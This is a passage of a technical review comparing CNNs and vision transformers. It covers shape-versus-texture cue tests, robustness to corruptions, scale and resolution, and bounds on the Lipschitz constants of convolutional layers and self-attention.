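Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet, and these edges alone lower accuracy considerably, though much less than shuffling does. When Burgert and colleagues copied only the lines of an 8-by-8 grid onto intact pictures, the basic ResNet-50 kept 54.0% of its accuracy, compared with 6.9% when they shuffled the pieces.

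The results still count against the simplest version of the texture account. Each piece of a 6-by-6 grid is about 37 pixels wide and keeps its texture. Geirhos and colleagues reported that a modified ResNet-50 limited to 33-by-33-pixel patches included the right class among its top five predictions for 86.4% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary network. Small patches evidently contain enough information for a network limited to them. If the ordinary ResNet-50 worked in the same way, shuffling larger pieces should have reduced its accuracy less, although the false edges make it hard to tell how much less.

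### Testing shape and texture in separate pictures

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports further faults in the original cue-conflict images. People could identify the shape in 78% of the images but the texture in only 42%. The networks' answers also depended on which labels were allowed. With all 1,000 ImageNet labels allowed, CNNs named the correct shape in 4% of cases and the correct texture in 21%. When the scoring considered only the experiment's own categories, the figures rose to 20% and 30%.

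The usual score, the shape share, is a ratio, so it also doesn't show how often a network recognises shapes or textures. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same share as one that recognises 80% and 20%. A higher share can therefore mean better use of shape or just worse use of texture.

Their replacement test shows shape and texture in separate pictures. Ten categories with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, appear as white outlines on black, and ten with distinctive surfaces, such as strawberries, appear as rearranged patches of texture. A network scores 1 if it ranks the correct label first among all 1,000, 1/2 if it ranks it second, 1/3 if third, and so on. Its shape sensitivity is its average score on the outlines, and its texture sensitivity is its average score on the patches.

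Texture made up 0.49 of the total for ResNet-50, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict pictures. The nearly even split does not prove that the network uses both cues equally in ordinary photographs, because the ratio depends on which categories the researchers chose and how hard they are. The pictures behind the 0.49 figure also never set the two cues against each other, so the test measures whether a network can use each cue, not which one it relies on when they conflict.

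Kim, Lee and colleagues validated the test partly by checking that training methods meant to encourage shape recognition raised the shape share. The test showed this increase for all four groups of methods, while the suppression test of Burgert and colleagues showed it clearly for only two. The check is reasonable, but it favours a test whose results match its designers' expectations.

The new test also gives a different result for adversarially trained networks, which learn from deliberately perturbed images. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) reported that this training shifted CNNs' preference from texture to shape on cue-conflict images. Kim, Lee and colleagues tested the cues in separate images and found no significant change in preference and no increase in sensitivity to either cue.

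### Vision transformers and CLIP models

The newer tests don't divide classifiers neatly into CNNs that use texture and transformers that use shape. In the suppression test, ViT-B/16 closely resembled the ResNet-50 with modern training. It kept a somewhat larger share of its accuracy when the filter smoothed the texture (92.1% against 86.7%) and nearly the same share when shuffling disrupted local shape (63.6% against 61.8%). The two ResNet-50s have the same design but differed by 34 points under that shuffling.

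Transformers also differ from one another. Kim, Lee and colleagues found that Swin, which combines information from nearby patches before distant ones, was more sensitive to shape than a plain ViT. Swin also kept more accuracy than ViT-B/16 after local shape was shuffled. These results are compatible because a network can recognise outlines well without depending on them when other cues are available.

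The CLIP transformer came closest to the human results overall, keeping 75.8% of its accuracy under local shape disruption, compared with 76.3% for people. Burgert and colleagues suggest that learning from captions makes the network rely more on a picture's meaning and less on surface detail. But CLIP also trained on about 400 million pictures, so the amount and variety of data could be responsible instead. In the test with separate cues, both OpenCLIP and DINOv2 significantly preferred shape. DINOv2 learned without captions, so captions are not necessary for such a preference.

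The same architecture can also rely on different cues depending on its training data. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on satellite and aerial images, smoothing the texture hurt performance much more than it did on ordinary photographs, and shuffling hurt it less. Fields and residential areas are easier to recognise by their repeating patterns than by their outlines. Removing colour substantially reduced performance on most of the medical datasets.

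## Are vision transformers less sensitive than CNNs once training is matched?

In Maheshwari's test, ViT-B/16 lost less accuracy than ResNet-50 under noise and slightly more under rotation, but the two networks were also trained differently. To attribute such a gap to attention or convolution, a comparison has to hold other influences fixed, including the training images, the network's size, and how the test images are resized and cropped. It also has to match the training recipe, which covers the optimiser, the length of training and the augmentation (random edits to the training images). None of the comparisons below controls everything, but the most closely matched ones find no general advantage for either family.

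### The early case for transformers

Many classifiers learn from a large collection of pictures (pretraining) and then train for a shorter time on ImageNet (fine-tuning). *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) compares ViTs and ResNets pretrained on the same three collections: ImageNet, the larger ImageNet-21k, and JFT-300M.

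The table shows one pair from the study. ViT-L/16 has 307 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and ResNet-101x3, a widened ResNet with 101 layers, has 401 million. The ImageNet-C scores are averages over 19 corruptions at five severities.

| Pretraining pictures | Network | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | ViT-L/16 | 76.5% | 49.3% | 27.2 |
| 1.3 million | ResNet-101x3 | 80.3% | 53.4% | 26.9 |
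| 12.8 million | ViT-L/16 | 85.1% | 70.0% | 15.1 |
| 12.8 million | ResNet-101x3 | 84.5% | 63.1% | 21.4 |
| 300 million | ViT-L/16 | 87.1% | 76.1% | 11.0 |
| 300 million | ResNet-101x3 | 86.3% | 69.2% | 17.1 |

When trained on 1.3 million images, the transformer and the CNN lost about the same amount of accuracy. With more training images, both lost less, and the transformer's drop in accuracy was about 6 points smaller than the CNN's. Bhojanapalli and colleagues concluded that ViTs are at least as robust as ResNets if they have enough pretraining data.

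Even when trained on ImageNet alone, the smaller ViT-B/16 did better than ResNet-101x1 on ImageNet-C, scoring 52.2% to 50.2%. Their clean accuracies were almost identical, but the transformer had nearly twice as many parameters.

Paul and Chen (2021), in *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, made a stronger claim for transformers. They compared ViT-L/16 with a CNN from BiT, a family of enlarged ResNets, both pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The transformer's mean corruption error was 45% of AlexNet's, while the CNN's was 58%. Better clean accuracy does not explain this lead, because the two models scored almost the same on clean images (85.2% for the transformer and 84.7% for the CNN).

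Bhojanapalli and colleagues also took their ResNets from BiT, so the two studies tested largely the same public networks, and this result is not an independent confirmation.

Paul and Chen attributed the transformer's lead to self-attention and better pretraining. But the ViT was also trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units, and with a different optimiser. Comparing the finished networks cannot separate the effects of these four factors.

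At the highest severity, the ViTs led except under contrast loss. One possible reason is that BiT uses group normalisation. Mehrbod and colleagues found that a group-normalised ResNet-50 withstood contrast loss much better than a batch-normalised one, so the BiT networks may have lacked a weakness common in older CNNs.

### A modern CNN closes the gap

*An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2022) added ConvNeXt to the comparison. ConvNeXt is a CNN that borrows several design choices from transformers, including layer normalisation, but does not use attention. The other networks were BiT, ViT and Swin, and all were pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

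The CNN ConvNeXt-L and the transformer Swin-L are almost the same size, with 196 and 195 million parameters. Their accuracies differed by less than 1.3 points on each of four test sets: artistic renditions, sketches, difficult photographs and a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set. The choice of CNN mattered much more than the choice between ConvNeXt and Swin, since ConvNeXt-L beat BiT, a CNN with twice as many parameters, by almost 18 points on the renditions.

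Pinto and colleagues found no clear winner across their tests, which included how well each network's confidence matched its accuracy. Their results undermine the general claim that attention makes a classifier robust. However, they did not test brightness changes, rotation or added noise, so their results don't show which type of network is less sensitive to those changes.

The appendix to *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* also shows how much preprocessing matters. The main tests resized every picture in the same way and cropped it to 224 by 224 pixels. Switching to the preprocessing recommended for each model, without changing the trained networks, raised the largest BiT network's clean accuracy from 78.2% to 84.5%. On the difficult photographs, the smallest BiT network improved from 11.0% to 26.9%, overtaking ViT-B/16 at 23.3%.

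Pretraining had a large effect on both families. Compared with training only on ImageNet, pretraining on ImageNet-21k raised ConvNeXt-B's score on the artistic renditions from 51.7% to 62.5% and Swin-B's from 47.2% to 59.8%. These gains of 11 to 13 points were larger than the difference between the two designs, which was 3 to 5 points.

### ConvNeXt and ViT at equal accuracy

Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2024), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, matched the networks more closely. Their supervised ConvNeXt-B (89 million parameters) and ViT-B/16 (87 million) were both pretrained on ImageNet-21k, and both scored 85.5% on clean ImageNet images. A second pair with the same designs was trained with CLIP on 400 million captioned images.

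The tests enlarged each picture before taking the central crop, moved the crop sideways, or changed the input resolution from the usual 224 pixels.

| Test | ConvNeXt, supervised | ViT, supervised | ConvNeXt, CLIP | ViT, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 85.5% | 85.5% | 66.3% | 67.0% |
| Enlarged 2 times | 78.3% | 70.6% | 50.4% | 52.5% |
| Enlarged 3 times | 68.5% | 54.8% | 33.3% | 36.1% |
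| Crop moved 100 pixels | 83.2% | 82.6% | 61.8% | 62.2% |
| Resolution of 112 pixels | 78.1% | 69.5% | 51.5% | 39.1% |
| Resolution of 640 pixels | 81.5% | 74.5% | 18.9% | 51.9% |

Among the supervised networks, ConvNeXt was clearly less sensitive than ViT to scale and resolution, and the two were nearly equal under shifts. The CLIP networks use the same two designs but did not show this pattern. The CLIP ConvNeXt lost slightly more accuracy than the CLIP ViT under threefold enlargement, and it failed almost completely at 640 pixels. Convolution alone therefore probably does not explain the difference between the supervised networks.

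Larger CLIP models, which had trained on two billion pictures, gave another result. ConvNeXt-Large scored 50.6% under threefold enlargement, while ViT-L/14 scored 41.4%.

Resolution results also varied greatly within the ConvNeXt family. At 640 pixels, the supervised ConvNeXt-Tiny scored 21.1% and ConvNeXt-Small scored 80.6%, although their clean accuracies differed by less than 2 points. Neither model uses attention, so attention cannot explain the gap.

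### What the comparisons held fixed

| Study | Matched | Not matched |
|---|---|---|
| Bhojanapalli and colleagues | Pretraining collection; model size, roughly | Training recipe, including augmentation |
| Paul and Chen | Pretraining collection; model size and computation, roughly | Optimiser and dropout |
| Pinto and colleagues | Pretraining collection; preprocessing in the main tests | Training recipe; model size in many pairs |
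| Vishniakov and colleagues | Pretraining collection, model size, computation and clean accuracy | Training recipe; number and quality of pictures seen |

None of the four matched augmentation, which is a serious gap. If only one network's training recipe includes random brightness changes or enlargements, that network has already trained on the kinds of changes used in the test.

Training both networks with an identical recipe can put one of them at a disadvantage. Pinto and colleagues describe an earlier comparison in which Bai and colleagues gave DeiT a recipe closer to that of a ResNet-50, shortening its training from 300 passes over the data to 100 and removing some of its augmentation. DeiT's performance fell considerably, so Pinto and colleagues left each network with the recipe that suited it best.

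Training CNNs and vision transformers with the same recipe helps isolate the effect of the architecture, but only under that recipe, which may suit one family better. Training each with its own best recipe is more useful to someone choosing a classifier, but then the recipe changes along with the architecture.

### How much do data and model size explain?

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) looked for trends across 36 models instead of comparing matched pairs. The training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. On average, the attack success rate was 3.2 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in data and 13.4 points lower for each tenfold increase in model size.

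The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified pictures that a change causes the model to misclassify. If a model classifies 800 pictures correctly and gets 200 of those wrong after the change, the rate is 25%. A fall of 3.2 percentage points would bring it to 21.8%.

Most of these "attacks" were ordinary or random edits, not searches for the worst case. Zimmerli and colleagues averaged the rates over six categories:

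- random changes to hue, saturation, contrast and brightness
- overlaid circles
- overlaid polygons
- objects moved onto artificial backgrounds
- the corruptions of ImageNet-C
- artistic renditions

Rotation of the picture was not among them, so the two trends say nothing direct about it.

Larger models also tend to have more training data, so the separate trends partly count the same effect twice. Zimmerli and colleagues therefore fitted both influences together:

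attack success rate = 137.67 − 0.46 · log₁₀(training pictures) − 12.53 · log₁₀(parameters).

In this fit, ten times more data at the same model size lowers the rate by only about half a point. The earlier studies found a large benefit from pretraining, but they compared the same designs before and after adding data, while the 36 models here also differ in training method and data quality. A weak average trend across such a mixed group does not show that more data would do little for a particular network.

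Model size also leaves large differences between models unexplained. DINOv2-S has slightly fewer parameters than ResNet-50 (23 million against 26 million), yet its average attack success rate was about 33%, compared with 48% for ResNet-50. That gap is larger than the average effect of a tenfold increase in size. Only three of the 36 models rely mainly on convolution, so the trends also can't show whether vision transformers are less sensitive than CNNs.

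### Worst-case pixel changes

Bhojanapalli and colleagues also searched for changes of at most one grey level per pixel value that would make the models misclassify images. In models pretrained on 300 million images, these changes reduced accuracy from 86.4% to 19.7% for ViT-L/16 and from 86.1% to 19.5% for ResNet-101x3. Unlike on ImageNet-C, the transformer had no advantage on this test.

However, the two networks were sensitive to changes in different directions. Changes designed to harm the transformer lowered the ResNet's accuracy by only 1.8 points, and those designed to harm the ResNet lowered the transformer's by 0.6 points.

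Fine-tuning on deliberately perturbed images can make networks more resistant to such changes. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tested this with 40 pretrained networks and six small datasets, grouping the networks by size and tuning the training settings for each combination. It measured accuracy on clean images, under ordinary corruptions and under three kinds of worst-case pixel change. CNNs with supervised pretraining on large collections often did best. This result applies to robust fine-tuning with limited data, but it is further evidence against a general advantage for attention-based networks.

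### What is left for architecture to explain

**Lighting.** Zimmerli and colleagues' individual results allow a closer comparison than their averages do. The table gives attack success rates, so lower is better. ResNet-50 was trained on 1.2 million images and the other four networks on 14 million. The "contrast" test multiplies pixel values by a random factor between 0.1 and 1.9, so it is closer to dimming and brightening than to ImageNet-C's contrast corruption.

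| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-L | ViT-L/16 | Swin V2-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 80.0% | 80.3% | 85.7% | 85.0% | 87.2% |
| Random brightness | 10.0% | 16.7% | 6.2% | 11.8% | 3.9% |
| Random "contrast" | 2.8% | 6.6% | 2.4% | 4.6% | 1.1% |
| ImageNet-C average | 39.3% | 25.1% | 19.9% | 21.3% | 16.4% |

ResNet-50 was less sensitive to brightness than ViT-B/16, despite being smaller and trained on less data, but it was much more sensitive to the corruptions of ImageNet-C. ConvNeXt-L was also less sensitive to brightness than ViT-L/16, but Swin V2-L did better than both. DINOv2-B, a transformer nearly the same size as ViT-B/16, had a rate of only 6.1% under random brightness. Transformers vary so much that we can't attribute any lighting advantage or disadvantage to attention itself. The way a network normalises its input could plausibly affect its sensitivity to lighting,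 but both CNNs and transformers can use normalisation that works on one picture at a time.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues searched 2,511 combinations of rotation (up to 30°) and shift (up to 16 pixels) for each of 1,000 pictures. ViTs with 16-pixel patches did about as well as comparable ResNets, but those with 32-pixel patches did much worse. Gruver and colleagues likewise found that the two families have similar rotation errors at equal accuracy. The evidence therefore supports patch size more than attention as the explanation for differences in sensitivity to rotation and shift. Vishniakov and colleagues tested scale and shift but not rotation, so their results don't measure sensitivity to rotation.

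The strongest evidence for an architectural difference comes from tests with added noise. IISER Bhopal's *Robustness Benchmarking of Convolutional and Transformer Architectures for Image Classification* covered 18 networks, 15 corruptions and five datasets, and found that ViTs were highly robust to noise but weak against environmental corruptions, while traditional CNNs showed the opposite pattern. The institute's announcement gives the direction of these differences but not their size. The noise result agrees with Maheshwari's. The environmental result is harder to reconcile with Paul and Chen, whose ViTs also did best on ImageNet-C's weather corruptions.

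Even ViTs' advantage under noise may not come from attention. Kim, Kawano and colleagues made ResNet-50 much more accurate under noise on some datasets just by replacing max pooling near its input with average pooling. ViTs don't have that max-pooling layer, so part of the gap may come from it. A fair test would compare a ViT and a CNN without max pooling under noise, with both trained on the same data and with the same augmentation.

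Which family is less sensitive to altered surface texture depends on training and model size. In the cue-conflict test, Vishniakov and colleagues' supervised ViT-B/16 followed shape in 39.8% of its decisions, compared with 33.3% for ConvNeXt-B. Among the largest CLIP models, however, ConvNeXt followed shape more often than the ViT (67.0% compared with 58.5%).

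## Does a finite global Lipschitz constant exist, and how loose are the known bounds?

Sensitivity tests show no general difference between CNNs and vision transformers, but on an unbounded input space, an ordinary CNN has a finite Lipschitz constant and a standard vision transformer does not. Both have a finite constant on actual images, though finding a bound small enough to certify anything is harder than showing that the constant is finite.

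### Why an ordinary CNN has a finite constant

A CNN applies its layers one after another. If the first layer f has constant L_f and the next layer g has constant L_g, then

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(x′))‖₂ ≤ L_g · ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₂ ≤ L_g · L_f · ‖x − x′‖₂.

The two layers together have a Lipschitz constant of at most L_g · L_f. The same argument extends to any number of layers, so the network has a finite constant if every layer does.

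A convolution multiplies its input by a fixed matrix W and adds a fixed bias. The bias cancels when we subtract the outputs for two inputs x and x′, leaving W(x − x′). The convolution's Lipschitz constant is therefore the largest factor by which W scales the length of any vector. This factor is the largest singular value of W, or its spectral norm ‖W‖₂.

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, and Luo and colleagues give constants for the other common parts.

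| Part of the network | Lipschitz constant (ℓ2 norm) |
|---|---|
| Convolution or weighted sum | Spectral norm of its matrix |
| ReLU | 1 |
| GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in transformers | About 1.13 |
| Max pooling | 1 |
| Batch normalisation, after training | Size of its largest fixed multiplier |
| Residual block, x + φ(x) | At most 1 + the constant of φ |

The constant for max pooling holds if the windows don't overlap. ResNet-50 uses 3-by-3 windows with a stride of 2, so a single input value can set four outputs, which makes the constant 2.

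For a plain chain of K weight layers with ReLUs between them, the result is the layer-product bound:

L ≤ ‖W₁‖₂ · ‖W₂‖₂ · … · ‖W_K‖₂.

The matrix of a convolution can be enormous. The first layer of ResNet-50 turns 150,528 values into 802,816, so its matrix would have about 121 billion entries, most of them zero. Power iteration estimates the spectral norm without writing the matrix down. It starts with a random input, applies the layer and then the layer's transpose, rescales the result and repeats. The input approaches the pattern that the layer amplifies most. Scaman and Virmaux obtain both multiplications at once from the gradient of ½‖f(x) − f(0)‖₂², which standard software can compute for any convolution. The estimate approaches the spectral norm from below, so a strict proof must also allow for the remaining error.

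### Why the product is too large

*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) calls the layer product the "trivial bound" and describes it as loose for networks with unconstrained weights. Two small matrices show why:

W₁ = diag(10, 0.1) and W₂ = diag(0.1, 10).

The first matrix multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the second matrix does the reverse. Each has a spectral norm of 10, so the product of the layers' norms is 100. But applying both matrices returns every vector unchanged, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1. Adding a ReLU between them changes neither number.

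The layer product is exact only if each layer's most amplified output points in the direction that the next layer amplifies most. In the example, the two directions are perpendicular.

The example overestimates by a factor of 10 per layer, and this error compounds with depth. Even a factor of 6.3 per layer would grow to 6.3⁵⁰, or about 10⁴⁰, over 50 layers. If the true constant were 1, a margin of 10 would give a certified radius of 7.1, but using the layer product would reduce it to about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁰. The size of the gap in an actual ResNet-50 has to be measured.

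Scaman and Virmaux analyse an idealised case in which each layer strongly amplifies a single direction, and the directions in neighbouring layers are random. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so almost nothing would be amplified twice. A ReLU can improve the match by switching off the units where the two directions disagree in sign, but even in the worst case only a fraction 1/π, about 32%, carries over. The layer product is then too large by a factor of at least π per ReLU layer, or about 97 for a network with five weight layers and four ReLU layers. Trained layers usually amplify several directions, and training may align them, so the real factor can be smaller.

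Residual blocks also loosen the bound, because the rule in the table ignores any cancellation between the input x and the branch output φ(x). If φ(x) = −x/2, the block x + φ(x) halves its input, so its Lipschitz constant is 0.5, but the rule gives 1.5. ResNet-50 has 16 residual blocks. If each were a plain sum x + φ(x) in which φ had a Lipschitz constant of 1, the rule would give a bound of 2¹⁶ = 65,536 for the 16 blocks together.

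### Overestimates in trained networks

Scaman and Virmaux compared the bounds, including their own tighter bound, SeqLip, with the steepest slopes they could find. Their first networks had only two inputs and 20 units per layer, so a fine grid over the inputs came close to the true constant. For the others, CNNs trained on MNIST, they used simulated annealing, a random search that gradually concentrates on the most promising inputs.

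| Network | Weight layers | Layer product | SeqLip | Steepest slope found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs | 4 | 33 | 21 | 6.6 |
| Two inputs | 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |
| CNN for MNIST | 4 | 174 | 86 | 25.5 |
| CNN for MNIST | 7 | 12,141 | 3,629 | 43.6 |
| CNN for MNIST | 10 | 4.5 million | 820,000 | 107.8 |
| AlexNet | 8 | 36 million | 5.5 million | Not measured |

For the ten-layer network with two inputs, the layer product is about 1,100 times the true constant. This is the clearest evidence that the bound itself is loose, because the true constant is nearly known for this network. For the ten-layer CNN, the ratio is about 42,000, but some of that may come from the annealing search missing the steepest point. On the two-input networks, annealing sometimes found only a third of the slope that the grid found.

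The layer-product bound gets looser as the network gets deeper. Going from four layers to ten multiplied the CNN's bound by about 26,000 but its steepest known slope by only about 4.

Even with the tighter AlexNet bound of 5.5 million, a margin of 10 would certify a radius of about 0.0000013. Brightening a picture by one grey level moves it about a million times that distance.

### Why nobody computes the constant exactly

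For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the Jacobian is W₂ · D · W₁, where D is a diagonal matrix with 1 for each active unit and 0 for each inactive one. The Lipschitz constant is the largest norm of this product over all the activation patterns that inputs can produce. A layer of 100 units allows up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10³⁰.

Scaman and Virmaux prove that computing the Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer, so no efficient algorithm works for every network unless P = NP. In their proof, they choose the weights so that the constant equals the maximum of a convex quadratic function on a cube, which is known to be hard to compute. According to Luo and colleagues, Jordan and Dimakis later showed that even a good approximation cannot be computed efficiently in general, under a standard assumption about how long such problems take to solve.

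Both are about the worst possible networks, so they don't rule out a tight bound for a particular trained network. Most later work has looked for such a bound.

### Tighter bounds and the networks they can handle

**SeqLip** searches each pair of neighbouring weight matrices for the pattern of active units that gives the most amplification. A layer of up to 20 units has at most about a million patterns, so all of them can be tried. Larger layers need a greedy search, which can miss the maximum and give too small a number. The AlexNet figure comes from a greedy search that also used only the 200 largest singular values of each layer, so it approximates an upper bound but isn't guaranteed to be one.

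**Semidefinite programs** treat all the layers together. LipSDP, the best known, uses a simple fact about ReLU. If the input to a unit changes by u, its output changes by some v between 0 and u, so v(u − v) ≥ 0. Each unit supplies one such inequality. The program gives each inequality a non-negative weight and looks for the smallest t for which the weighted inequalities imply

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖₂² ≤ t · ‖x − x′‖₂².

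The bound is then √t. For the two diagonal matrices with a ReLU between them, the method gives exactly 1 instead of 100.

The program needs a lot of memory because it works with a square matrix that has a row for every input value and every hidden unit. A 224-by-224 color image alone accounts for 150,528 rows, so the matrix, written out in full, would have more than 22 billion entries even without the hidden units.

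*ECLipsE* (2024) replaces the one large program with a sequence of small ones, each the size of a single layer's weight matrix. A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, replaces each small program with a formula. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) reports that ECLipsE's memory use does not grow with depth and that its bounds are nearly as tight as LipSDP's, while ECLipsE-Fast's are usually looser. ECLipsE can therefore handle deep networks, but wide layers remain an obstacle, and the early layers of an ImageNet classifier are extremely wide.

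**Bound propagation** bounds the local Lipschitz constant around a single image instead of the global one. It starts from the range each pixel value may take and computes, layer by layer, the range of inputs each unit can receive. A unit's ReLU is always on if this range is entirely positive and always off if it is entirely negative. Only units whose range contains zero, called unstable units, make the Jacobian uncertain.

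Each unstable unit loosens the bound. If the input to a ReLU lies between −1 and 3, the lowest straight line that stays above the ReLU on that range rises from 0 at an input of −1 to 3 at an input of 3. At an input of 0, the line gives 0.75, while the true output is 0. This error carries into later layers, which add more. A wider region around the picture makes more units unstable, so the bound is tightest for tiny changes and loosens as the region grows.

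Branch-and-bound methods reduce the error by splitting an unstable unit into two cases, on and off, and bounding each separately. With k unstable units, there can be up to 2^k cases. Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, applied bound propagation and branching to CNNs with up to 17 million parameters, and only a few runs ran out of memory. ResNet-50 isn't much bigger, at 26 million parameters, but the images and input regions in their tests were small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and an ImageNet image has 49 times as many. Each CIFAR-10 value could change by at most two grey levels, while ImageNet-C's mildest brightness setting adds about 25.

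Luo and colleagues describe LipMIP, which computes the **exact local Lipschitz constant** over a region by writing the on-off choices of the ReLUs as an integer program. It handles the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms but not the ℓ2 norm, and its running time can grow exponentially because the problem is NP-hard.

CLEVER, another method in the survey by Luo and colleagues, samples gradients near an image and uses extreme value theory to estimate the largest one. It works on large networks because it needs only gradients, but its estimate is not a certified bound.

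| Method | What it provides | Size it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Layer product | Global upper bound | Any ordinary CNN |
| SeqLip, all patterns | Tighter global upper bound | About 20 units per layer |
| SeqLip, greedy search | Approximation to that bound | AlexNet |
| LipSDP | Much tighter global upper bound | Limited by total number of units |
| ECLipsE | Nearly as tight as LipSDP | Deep networks with moderately wide layers |
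| Bound propagation with branching | Local upper bound | 17 million parameters, small pictures |
| LipMIP | Exact local constant, ℓ1 or ℓ∞ | Limited by number of unstable units |

### Attention has no constant on an unbounded space

None of the global methods in the table applies directly to a standard vision transformer, because attention weights depend on the input. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that standard dot-product attention is not Lipschitz on an unbounded space in any ℓp norm.

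A small case contains the whole idea. Let each token, the vector that represents a patch, be a single number, and let all the trained weights equal 1. Attention then computes

f_i = Σ_j P_ij x_j, with P_ij = exp(x_i x_j) / Σ_k exp(x_i x_k).

If the three tokens are 0, a and −a, the first token's product with every token is 0, so its three attention weights are all 1/3 and its output is (0 + a − a)/3 = 0.

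Now raise the first token slightly, to s. Its products with the second and third tokens become sa and −sa, so weight moves from the third token to the second at a rate proportional to a. Each unit of weight that moves carries a value proportional to a as well. The derivative of the first output with respect to the first token is

2a²/3 + 1/3.

The first term is the variance of the three tokens, and the second is the first token's weight on itself. The derivative is 1 for a = 1, 67 for a = 10 and 6,667 for a = 100. Since a can be as large as we like, no finite L works.

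The function is steep only in a very narrow region. With a = 100, raising the first token from 0 to 0.01 moves its output from 0 to about 57.5. When the token reaches 0.1, nearly all the weight is on the second token, and the derivative has fallen from 6,667 to about 0.46. A global Lipschitz constant must be at least as large as the derivative at the steepest point, even if almost no input comes near it.

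### Softmax is not the cause

Softmax, the function that turns the products into weights, has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1/2 in every ℓp norm with p ≥ 1, as Nair (2025) proved in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*. Many earlier papers had assumed 1, and one had used 1/4.

The upper bound has a short proof:

1. If softmax produces weights s₁, …, s_n, its Jacobian has s_i(1 − s_i) on the diagonal and −s_i s_j elsewhere.
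2. The absolute values in row i add up to s_i(1 − s_i) + s_i Σ_{j≠i} s_j. The other weights sum to 1 − s_i, so the total is 2s_i(1 − s_i).
3. The product s(1 − s) is never more than 1/4, so no row adds up to more than 1/2.
4. The largest row sum is the Jacobian's norm for ℓ∞. The matrix is symmetric, so the same limit holds for ℓ1, and a standard inequality extends it to every norm in between.

The limit is also tight. When two weights approach 1/2 and the rest approach zero, the slope approaches 1/2.

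Dot-product self-attention has no finite global Lipschitz constant because of the operations around softmax. The products x_i x_j change faster when the tokens are large, and the attention weights then multiply those same large tokens. Using 1/2 instead of 1 as the Lipschitz constant of softmax can at best halve the terms of a bound that involve softmax.

### Limited pixel values and layer normalisation

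Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih note that the Lipschitz constant is finite once the inputs are bounded, as pixel values are. All the operations in a standard vision transformer have continuous derivatives, so the Jacobian norm is continuous and has a maximum on the closed and bounded set of possible images. That maximum is the Lipschitz constant. This proves that a finite constant exists but doesn't show how large it is.

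Layer normalisation affects the size in two opposite ways. It transforms each token x by

LN(x) = γ · (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the token's entries, γ and β are learned, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

Normalisation helps by limiting the length of its output. With γ = 1 and β = 0, a token of 768 numbers has a length of at most √768, or about 27.7. Most transformers normalise tokens just before attention, so attention never receives the arbitrarily long tokens that would prevent it from having a finite Lipschitz constant.

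The harmful effect of normalisation is that it amplifies small differences. The Jacobian that Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih derive implies that its slope is at most the largest entry of γ divided by √(σ² + ε). With γ = 1, the slope is about 1 for a token with σ = 1. As σ approaches zero, the slope rises to 1/√ε, which is 1,000 for the common setting ε = 10⁻⁶. This also applies to CNNs that use layer normalisation, such as ConvNeXt. They still have a finite global constant, but each normalisation can multiply the bound by 1,000.

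The worst cases for normalisation and attention can coincide. Normalisation is steepest for a token whose entries are almost equal, and it maps that token close to zero. If the other tokens are long and point in opposite directions, the tokens are again arranged as 0, a, −a. With 196 tokens, squared lengths of 768 and unit weights, attention multiplies a change in the near-zero token by about 764, and the two steps together multiply a change in the original token by about 764,000.

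Whether any image can produce such a token depends on the trained network. In the first block, the patch embedding would have to cancel the variation in its position embedding almost exactly. A bound that multiplies the worst case of each layer allows for such a token even if no image can produce one.

### Bounds for attention on limited tokens

Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, studied attention on n tokens whose length is at most R. For one attention head, with value matrix V and a matrix A that combines the weights used to compare tokens, they prove that the constant is at most

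√3 · ‖V‖₂ · √(‖A‖₂² R⁴ (4n + 1) + n).

The bound grows with the square root of the number of tokens and the square of their length, R. For 196 tokens with R² = 768 and both matrices of norm 1, it is about 37,000.

Castin and colleagues also construct inputs at which the slope grows like √n, so no upper bound can grow more slowly than that at realistic numbers of tokens. The value of 37,000 may still be loose, because in the same example, with A and V equal to the identity matrix, their lower bound is about 14 and the arrangement of tokens described above reaches about 764.

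A further theorem shows why large tokens are usually less harmful than the R² in the bound suggests. As a fixed arrangement of tokens is scaled up, each token's attention settles on a single token, possibly itself, and the slope eventually stays below about ‖V‖₂√n however large the tokens become. This holds for all arrangements except a set with zero volume. One exception is 0, a, −a, because the attention of a token at exactly zero never settles.

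The measurements in the same paper come from language models. On passages of up to 100 tokens, the slope of attention layers in BERT and in an untrained GPT-2 grew roughly like n^(1/4), more slowly than the worst case. In the trained GPT-2, it could grow faster than √n, apparently because longer passages also had larger tokens. Cutting a picture into patches of 8 by 8 pixels instead of 16 by 16 gives a vision transformer four times as many tokens. If the n^(1/4) rate carried over, this would raise the slope of an attention layer by about 41%, while the √n rate would double it.

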